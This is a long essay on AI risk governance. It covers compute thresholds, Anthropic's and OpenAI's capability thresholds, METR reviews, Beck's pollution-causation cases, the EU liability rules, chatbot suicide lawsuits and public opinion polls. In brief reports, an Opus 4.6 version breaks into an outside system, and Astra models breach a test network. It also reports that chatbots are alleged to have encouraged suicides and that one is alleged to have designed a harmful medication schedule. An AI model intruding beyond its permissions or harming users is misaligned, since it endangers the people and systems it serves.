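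The rules for counting computation can matter too. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and 3 × 10²⁴ to have another model write text for it to learn from. The European rules count both, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a developer close to its 10²⁶ threshold could argue for leaving out the operations used to generate it.

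A company with one model above 10²⁶ training operations is a "frontier developer" under SB 53, and Anthropic accepts that it has duties under the law. But those duties mainly concern the models above the threshold. The forum user Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 being above it, and guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below. If he is right, the early version of Opus 4.6 that broke into an outside system in January was not legally a frontier model, and Anthropic would not have had to report the break-in as a critical safety incident even if someone had been hurt.

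Outsiders can only guess at these sizes, which is itself a weakness of the law. A California official who relied on public estimates would probably have thought that SB 53 covered more of Anthropic's models than it does. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would help only until developers needed less computing power again. A power like the Commission's to designate smaller models would remain useful for longer, provided officials could find out which ones to designate.

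### A limit on what a model has learned

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do. Such a limit would not become outdated as algorithms improved, because it would apply to what the model had learned rather than the effort used to train it.

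Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures in reply, but thought a limit based on loss had three drawbacks that developers would need to deal with. One is that loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

Developers could also cheat a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse than a normal model, so its loss would make it look weaker than it is. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development, and harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

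Anthropic's figures show why such a limit should apply before release. They include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored significantly higher than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

AI that takes over AI research could make every other danger arrive faster, so Anthropic has a threshold for it. The company has changed this threshold more than once. In March 2025 it adopted two levels, the lower for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work and the higher for one that could dramatically speed up progress.

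In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. But Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that ruling out that level was becoming hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was in force when the company issued its August risk report. It no longer has a separate threshold for entry-level work, although it says earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial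 cause.

An earlier wording, from February, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the rate of progress and said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

The two readings differ greatly, as an example in the policy helps to show. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic improvement in one year.

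Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so doubling their productivity does not make algorithms improve twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Doubling the labour would make them improve only about 1.4 times as fast and speed up overall progress by about 20 per cent. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity and still be far from the threshold.

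Anthropic probably meant the rate of progress all along, and that rate is the better measure of how quickly danger is approaching. But in clarifying this, the company itself ruled out a reading under which models would have crossed the threshold much sooner.

### Too close to call

Anthropic's February risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. In its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that most of the tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so that conclusion rested on the claim that models could not replace entry-level researchers.

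Anthropic had surveyed its staff about this. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing response as a "no". The report had also neglected the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had reported the model automating a major field of research since its release.

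Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. But the company still estimated that its research speed had less than doubled. In November, METR accepted that the risk was low but thought the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

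These two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. However, they leave it unclear whether Anthropic should already have acted as if its models had crossed the threshold. The company set that threshold at double, well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the evidence could not show whether the models had crossed it.

The policy favours the company when the evidence is inconclusive, because a model counts as having met the threshold only if "we determine" that it has. Cotra thinks the models have already crossed it, and quotes Anthropic's filing to go public, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra did not take part in METR's study or see the redacted evidence.

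Anthropic would not have to stop if a model crossed the threshold, but it would have to delay development if it had a clear lead over its competitors. If the risk report on the model were heavily redacted, it would also need an outside review. Otherwise, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

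### Weapons and the promise about acceptable risk

Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Under the 2025 policy, a model met the threshold if it could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A model now meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop a weapon that might do as much damage as COVID-19.

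It is hard to say whether the new threshold is higher, because replacing a leading specialist is more demanding than helping a programme, but the team no longer has to belong to a state. The revised policy has the clear advantage of comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the comparison moved forward each year, every new model would seem to add only a little to what people could already do, and none might ever cross the threshold.

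A lower threshold applies to known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use one. Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards for such models, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. But even a well-chosen threshold won't protect people if the company doesn't notice that its safeguards are off. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company discovered that it had left a gap in these classifiers for eleven months, and it raised its rating of the risk in August.

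The biggest change in 2026 was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that dropping the commitment broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

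Anthropic is right that the total risk matters more to the public than the risk from one company, which is also Beck's point about the poisoners. If five developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. But each of the five could use Anthropic's argument, citing the other four as the reason it cannot stop. The argument supports a common limit much better than letting each company decide whether to exempt itself.

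The policy contains some protection against this. Anthropic must openly acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant, and the board and the trust must approve any decision that depends heavily on comparisons with competitors. These checks are useful, but everyone who carries them out is part of the company's own governance.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra had met this threshold.

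Outsiders were able to check the claim. On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access. The institute still concluded that the results supported the "Critical" rating for both models.

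It is much easier to hold a company to a threshold that outsiders can test. OpenAI also chose its own threshold, but a government institute could test it by building a network and seeing whether the models broke in. METR needed private data, which the public still cannot see, to check how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

Crossing the threshold for a "Critical" rating meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards, but it did not keep the models off the market.

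*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* criticizes Anthropic's August report for having no threshold, chapter or rating for cyberattacks. The company said in February that its reports cover "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", and according to its policy, it handles other dangers elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice. He is right, especially since Claude models had already broken into real systems during tests. The absence of cyberattacks from the list is Beck's blank spot, and a reader who saw only ratings of "low" might easily overlook it.

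### Would an aircraft engineer accept "low"?

Older industries often state how much risk they accept as a number. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year. Aviation regulators expect each type of failure that could bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours. A rating of "low" is less precise, because one reader may take it to mean one chance in a hundred and another may take it to mean one in a million. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree on the word while disagreeing about the risk by a factor of thousands.

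The usual objection to setting a numerical limit on AI risk is that any number would be a guess, because AI has nothing like aviation's decades of accident records. In a 2024 paper on risk thresholds, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung found that a stated level of risk is more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to use stated levels of risk to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

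Suppose a government would accept at most one chance in 10,000 a year of an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. If about twenty groups a year would try, each group's chance of success can be at most about one in 200,000. Experts could then discuss which of the model's abilities would raise the chance above that. The estimate of twenty might be badly wrong, but critics could at least dispute it and offer another.

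Publishing a number for a risk, rather than calling it "low", also lets people check whether the number was too optimistic. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of these reactors were outside the United States, so the comparison with the American target is rough, but it gives people a reason to ask whether regulators were too confident.

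Koessler and her colleagues' approach seems the best available, but someone still has to choose the one in 10,000 figure. An engineer can work out what follows from that figure but has no special authority to decide that the public should accept it. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 specifies what chance of a catastrophe those third parties should treat as too high.

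## How harm is traced to a cause and who pays

Unless the acceptable level of risk is zero, some people will be hurt even if every company keeps to it. They can sue for compensation, but they normally have to prove what harmed them and who was responsible. Beck thought this requirement protected polluters best in the most polluted places.

### One chimney among many

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes pollution damage must pay for it. Beck objected in *Risk Society* that there is usually no single polluter. Many chimneys emit the same gases, and the illnesses linked to those gases, such as bronchitis, have other causes too. A mother would have to show that one factory's sulphur dioxide made her son ill, rather than a virus, a damp bedroom or the factory next door. Beck thought that here too, demanding strict proof left most of the harm unrecognised.

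Beck's German example was a lead crystal works at Altenstadt in Bavaria, whose operators stood trial for polluting the air. By Beck's account, flecks of lead and arsenic had fallen on the town, fluoride fumes had etched the windows, and residents had rashes, nausea and headaches. Everyone could see the white dust coming out of the chimneys. On the tenth day, the judge offered to drop the charges in return for a payment of 10,000 marks. Three other glassworks nearby emitted the same pollutants, which had helped the defendants. Beck observed that the more firms pollute, the less any one of them can be blamed for.

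The neighbours had little evidence of their own. According to the federal government's reply to questions from Green members of parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Flußsäure-Schäden in Altenstadt an der Waldnaab*, 1984), authorities did not publish plans or invite objections before approving plants that polish glass with hydrofluoric acid. Plants had to measure their gas emissions continuously only if these exceeded two kilograms an hour, because the equipment cost about 100,000 marks and the government thought this too much for a small works. Officials also had to keep measurements confidential if the data could reveal trade secrets. Residents might therefore have been unable to show what came out of a chimney, even if it was the only one in town.

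Altenstadt was a criminal case, though, so a civil judgment from 1987 is a better example of Beck's point. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim of a forest owner whose trees were dying from air pollution. He had sued the state because the pollution came from too many distant sources for him to name one.

### What the judges did in Yokkaichi

Beck contrasted the German courts with those in Japan, where he said judges already accepted a causal connection if statistics linked pollution levels to a disease. The leading case came from Yokkaichi, a port city where asthma and bronchitis rose sharply after a petrochemical complex opened in 1959. *Has Japan Learned the Lessons of Past Pollution Crises?* says that in 1967 a group of patients sued six of the complex's thirteen companies. In July 1972, Judge Kiyoshi Yonemoto ordered the six to pay a total of 88.21 million yen. NZPA-Reuter's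 *Air polluters to pay damages* called the ruling Japan's first court decision on industrial responsibility for air pollution.

The patients had to overcome both of Beck's obstacles. Asthma has many causes, so they relied on epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed in a population. Katsumi Yoshida, a professor of medicine who had studied the city's patients, explained the evidence to the court. The judges wanted more than a correlation, so they asked whether exposure came before the illness, whether heavier exposure went with more illness, whether the pattern of illness matched the pattern of smoke, and whether the explanation made biological sense.

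Japan's Civil Code makes people who jointly cause harm each liable for all of it, even if nobody can tell which of them caused it. The court applied this rule to the six companies. Three of them were so closely integrated that the court held each responsible for the smoke of all three.

Beck was right about the outcome but gave a misleading impression of the law. According to *Reevaluating the Role of the Tort Liability System in Japan* (2020), Japan's Supreme Court requires a "strong probability" that would leave a reasonable person without doubt, but not scientific certainty. German civil courts use a very similar formula. The two countries' codes also have similar rules for cases with several possible wrongdoers, because Japan based its code on the German one in the 1890s. But German courts generally applied their rule only where each defendant could have caused the whole injury alone.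 The two countries' courts reached different results with similar legal texts because the judges differed over what counted as evidence and who counted as acting together.

Easier proof would not have been enough for many victims. In Minamata, a chemical plant owned by the Chisso company was the only source of the mercury that poisoned people who ate local fish. Upham, in *Litigation and Moral Consciousness in Japan* (1976), estimates that researchers had enough evidence for a court perhaps as early as 1957, yet the victims did not sue until 1969. He attributes very little of the delay to doubt about the cause. Families had hidden the illness for fear of being shunned, and in 1959 patients had signed away their future rights for payments of at most $833. When 138 plaintiffs won in 1973, the highest awards were about five times what a government mediator had arranged for families who did not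 sue.

Japan's parliament then went further than the courts. Under a 1973 law, people who had one of several listed lung diseases and had lived long enough in a designated polluted area could receive compensation without proving what had caused their illness. Much of the money came from a levy on sulphur emissions. *The 1973 Japanese Law for the Compensation of Pollution-Related Health Damage* warns Americans against dismissing the scheme as a response to a "tragic quirk" of Japanese experience, because studies had repeatedly linked air pollution to lung disease in the United States too.

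Japan's compensation scheme inevitably paid some people whose bronchitis came from smoking. Industry complained about this more strongly as the air improved. Yoshida, Morio and Yokoyama report that sulphur dioxide levels fell greatly after Japan began limiting total emissions in 1972, but the number of recognised patients kept rising. The government stopped accepting new patients in 1988.

### When a disease becomes twice as common

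Statistics can show how many people a pollutant has made ill without showing which ones. Suppose that 100 people a year get a certain disease in a town with clean air. In an equally large town with polluted air, the number is R times as high. The pollution then accounts for 100R − 100 of the 100R cases, and the share of cases due to it is

(R − 1)/R.

If the statistics are the only evidence, every patient has the same chance of having been harmed by the pollution. Let R be the disease rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. American civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, so all the patients win if R is above 2 and all lose if it is below 2.

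| | R = 1.8 | R = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the polluted town | 180 | 220 |
| Patients made ill by the pollution | 80 | 120 |
| Share due to the pollution | 44% | 55% |
| Patients compensated under "more likely than not" | 0 | 220 |

When R rises from 1.8 to 2.2, the harm grows by half, but the company goes from paying nothing to paying almost twice the cost of the harm it caused. A stricter standard only moves this jump to a higher R. If "strong probability" meant 80 per cent, the company would pay nothing until R reached 5.

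The formula assumes that the two towns are otherwise alike and that the pollution only adds new cases. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that an exposure may also bring forward an illness someone would have had later. The share due to the exposure can then be higher than (R − 1)/R, because it made some of the 100 ordinary patients ill sooner. Evidence about an individual patient can also raise or lower the odds. A patient who never smoked and lived beside the factory has a stronger claim than a heavy smoker who moved to town last year.

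Patients also need somebody to have measured R. In *Trans-Science in Torts* (1986), Wagner notes that epidemiological data existed for only 14 per cent of more than 400 chemicals under international review for links to cancer. She argues that when courts insist on such data, companies face no liability until there is a body count. Under her proposal, a patient would have to show that they had been substantially exposed, that their injury was consistent with that exposure, and that the company had negligently sold a product it should have known was seriously dangerous. The company would then have to prove, for example, that the product was safe or that the patient had little exposure to it.

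### Paying for a share

Under proportional liability, a company pays each patient a share of the loss equal to the probability that it caused the illness. At R = 1.8, it pays 180 patients 44 per cent each, which adds up to 80 full losses. This equals the harm it did, so it has the right incentive to spend money on filters. The lawyer David Rosenberg argued for this rule in 1984. Courts can also divide liability among companies according to how much each emits.

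The main objection is that every individual payment is wrong. The 80 people the company made ill receive less than half of their losses, and the 100 it did not harm receive the same share. Someone who thinks courts exist to make wrongdoers repair the wrongs they did will dislike this, even if the company pays the correct total. But the all-or-nothing rule also makes mistakes about individuals, and at R = 1.8 it leaves all 80 with nothing.

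Small increases in risk pose a more practical problem. If pollution raises the risk of a disease by 5 per cent (R = 1.05), it accounts for under 5 per cent of cases. When a study finds a difference that small, the cause may be diet instead. If the disease is common, thousands of people could also bring claims that cost more to process than they are worth. Courts would probably need to set a minimum share below which nobody can sue, which would create another all-or-nothing cutoff, though a lower one.

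Dividing liability between companies can also hurt victims if some of the companies have gone bankrupt. In 2006, Britain's House of Lords ruled that each employer that had exposed a worker to asbestos owed only its own share of the damages for mesothelioma. Parliament reversed the ruling within three months and made each employer liable for the full damages, so that widows would not lose the shares owed by employers that no longer existed.

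### Europe's new rules for defective software

AI poses Beck's problem in a new form. One company may train a model, a second may build it into a product, and a third may use that product, so a person who is harmed may be unable to tell which of them made the mistake. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products marketed from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

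Several rules make it easier for a claimant to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

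In technically complex cases, proof may remain excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows that what remains unproved is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose an AI health app tells a patient to take ten times the right dose and she dies. Her family may not know why the model got the dose wrong, but they can point to the recommendation, ask for the company's test records, and argue that an overdose is the kind of harm to expect from such an error. If the company refuses to hand over the records, it must prove that the app was not defective. The workers from whom the Saranac laboratory's sponsors hid the dangers of asbestos had no such protections.

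These rules cover fewer harms than Beck would have wanted. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. They can't claim for lost wages alone or for discrimination. A company generally isn't liable for a product it never put on the market. It can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, unless a member state decides otherwise. This defence may become important for neural networks, because their makers can truthfully say that science cannot yet explain them. A court should ask whether testing could have revealed the failure, which is much easier to answer than why it happened.

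In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people suing for fault under national law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a claimant sued. If a company had breached a relevant duty and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that the proposal overlapped with the product rules and the AI Act.

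The withdrawal may make little difference in cases of death, because the product rules are stronger there. It matters more for the woman whom a hiring program ranked too low, because she missed out on a job, and the employer that used the program may be as much to blame as the company that made it. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to an employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, but she has to find those facts first. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant, Galina Meister, had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what grounds, although a refusal to say anything could count against the employer. The withdrawn law would have helped applicants most in finding such facts.

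### The chatbot lawsuits

American families are testing whether older liability rules apply to AI. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed. Conway allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what had caused her son's death.

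Many of the cases are now against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued the company in San Francisco. They said its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody had stopped the conversations. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

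California's courts have since coordinated many such cases to be handled together, 33 of them by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed the Lebanese family's negligence suit in October. The central question, whether the law can hold the developer responsible, is still open. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published in November, describes the families as learning the answer.

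To win a product liability case, plaintiffs have to show that a design defect or a missing warning was a substantial factor in a user's death, though not necessarily the only cause. Companies can reply that the user's own decision broke the chain of causation, which is how courts have traditionally treated suicide, with some exceptions. Plaintiffs usually attack the chatbot's design, as the mother does in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, partly because a claim about what the chatbot said invites a free speech defence. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute causation.

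These cases involve one chatbot, rather than Altenstadt's many chimneys, and there is often a dated transcript of everything it wrote. But suicide, like asthma, has several causes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. R can't be estimated from this figure alone, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, and it may help some of them. Researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions of the model, and OpenAI holds most of the records.

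Even if R is low across all users, some claims could still succeed. A chatbot could prevent more deaths than it causes and still have encouraged a particular teenager, and a transcript may be good evidence of that. The company's figures on how often ChatGPT suggests a helpline are relevant to judging the design, but they can't show what happened in one conversation.

Causation may be easier to prove when the harm involves medical advice. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026 over a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, which they say ChatGPT designed. Doctors already know that reducing such medication can bring on seizures. Causation is harder to prove when the harm comes through another person's crime. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI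 has asked a federal court to dismiss the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

State governments can avoid much of this argument by suing over misleading statements, which generally doesn't require proof that the chatbot caused any particular death. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa's suit includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Such cases may change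 how OpenAI behaves, but penalties paid to a state do not compensate bereaved families.

### A catastrophe with nobody left to pay

All of these rules depend on the defendant having enough money to pay. Suppose a developer with $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most its $100 billion, so its own expected liability is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would save everyone else nearly $5 billion a year but save the company only $50 million, so liability alone gives the company no reason to buy it.

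Japanese law made the operator of the Fukushima nuclear reactors liable without limit, but after the 2011 accident the operator could not pay, and the government had to rescue it and take control. Compulsory insurance can help with moderate accidents, since an insurer has a reason to inspect the plant and charge more for a dangerous one, but no insurer can cover a $10 trillion loss.

If everyone is dead, no one can bring a claim either, so liability can influence a developer only through cases about earlier, smaller accidents. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in such cases to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. In the example, $9.9 trillion of the damage could never be collected. If there were 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, a court would add a thousandth of that, $9.9 billion, to the damages for each accident.

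This would give developers a strong reason to prevent near misses, but also to hide them. The figure of 1,000 would be a guess, and a catastrophe might happen without an earlier accident to warn of it. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. If an accident did $1 million of damage, Weil's award would be 9,900 times that amount, so legislators would probably have to authorise it, and courts might still strike it down.

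The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the sort of accident he has in mind. Europe's new product rules would not have covered it, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI had not released the models. Hugging Face could still sue under ordinary negligence law, but the award would normally reflect only its own losses from the attack, not the harm a more capable model might have done to everyone else.

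## What say the public has in defining AI risk

Some West German parents blamed air pollution for their children's pseudo-croup. Beck called such parents "private alternative experts". They could not prove that pollution was the cause, but they found serious faults in the official case. They learned that children fell ill surprisingly often when the air briefly contained 200 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre. German rules permitted 400, four times what the World Health Organization considered acceptable.

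The parents also worked out that officials kept their results below the limit by averaging peaks from heavily polluted neighbourhoods with readings from wooded residential ones. They objected that their children were not getting sick from the average value. For example, if three monitors in a city read 500, 100 and 100, the average is about 233, well within the limit, but children living near the first monitor are breathing air well above it.

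### How parents become counter-experts

The parents first had to stop seeing the coughing fits as fate, and they did so once they heard that polluted air threatened infants as well as trees. They could then join with other families to show that the coughing was more than one household's bad luck. They also compared the official limit with published research and asked where the readings came from. None of this takes a medical degree, and anyone with enough patience can check an average.

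But the parents still depended on scientists. The figure of 200 came from other people's investigations, and the parents could not tell from a child's cough which pollutant was responsible, or whether any was, since viruses cause most croup. In 1991 Joel Schwartz and colleagues reported that croup cases in five German communities rose with the amount of dust and nitrogen dioxide in the air. So the parents were probably right that dirty air mattered, but the sulphur dioxide in their slogan may not have been the main cause.

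Beck wanted people like these parents to have a formal say. In his 2009 article, he raised the question of democratising the relations of definition, and argued that people who are the "living side effects" of others' risk decisions have a right to take part in those decisions. He included foreigners, and thought the interests of vulnerable people abroad should rank above those of one's fellow citizens. He admitted that this would require radically reconstructing national and international law. The article does not describe a procedure, such as a vote or a jury, so his proposal is hard to judge without looking at how public consultation works now.

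### What Americans tell pollsters

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, and almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when it went from 38 to 52 per cent. Pew Research Center describes Americans as increasingly wary, but the share has hardly changed since 2023, although AI models have changed enormously. The wording of the question may partly explain this, because someone whose mild concern turns into dread would still give the same answer.

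Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The survey listed 20 possible harms. Of the respondents, 64 per cent were worried about job loss, 56 per cent about becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52 per cent about misinformation. They were more concerned about criminals, terrorists and surveillance than about AI "going rogue". While 71 per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, only 20 per cent trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Even fewer, 15 per cent, trusted AI companies to do so, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts.

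Anthropic has also compared the public's expectations of AI with those of its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 per cent of US adults and 91 per cent of Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey polled 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, using mostly the same questions.

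In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about how those abilities would affect jobs. Better information might narrow such a gap. The staff know the technology better, but they also work for a company whose value depends on it.

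The study's main findings concern capabilities, productivity and jobs, so they don't show that the public only needs to catch up. Two people can agree that AI will make Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 and still disagree about how much danger is worth accepting to get them.

### How the question defines the risk

Pew's phrase "in daily life" brings to mind customer service and homework, and probably not an unreleased model in a laboratory. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the statement against superintelligence, asked 2,000 American adults about "advanced AI" that autumn. In that poll, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The two results are compatible, but a politician could use the first to call for rules on chatbots in schools and the second to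 call for a ban on frontier training.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey with an even narrower question. A Harvard audience was surveyed before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Respondents were asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question did not cover lesser harms, so someone who expected AI to put half the country out of work could still answer zero.

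Lists have a similar effect, since a harm that the company leaves off cannot rank first. The figures also depend on the cutoff for counting someone as worried. Anthropic included anyone who chose at least "somewhat worried", the second of five points. Counting only the top two points could have produced much smaller figures. Even with the low cutoff, most respondents were not worried about 17 of the 20 harms.

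Different surveys can also make the same fear look more or less important. Loss of control ranked fairly low on Anthropic's list. But in an interview summarised by Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew described the public as driven by fears that AI will degrade core human abilities and that nobody can fundamentally control it.

Anthropic then had to interpret the fear of dependency. It asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI disappeared tomorrow. Only about a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. The company concluded that the fear was mostly "anticipatory". That conclusion is partly fair, but the question covered only people's own reliance on AI. A teacher who never uses AI may worry about her pupils' dependency, and educators were among the most worried groups.

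### California asks its residents

In a deliberative exercise, people discuss a subject before they recommend anything, which should give them more freedom than a pollster's list does. California ran a large one on AI in 2026 through its online programme, Engaged California, but the state chose the subject. According to *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Governor of California, 2026), officials wanted to know how AI was affecting people's work and the economy, and what the state should do about it.

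Any California resident could answer questions about AI online from May to early July. Officials would then choose members of small discussion groups by lottery from participants who had expressed interest, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. The state also used AI to turn residents' input into policy recommendations, Government Technology reports.

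The results appeared on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), based on the governor's own announcement, lists the three themes with the most support:

- holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
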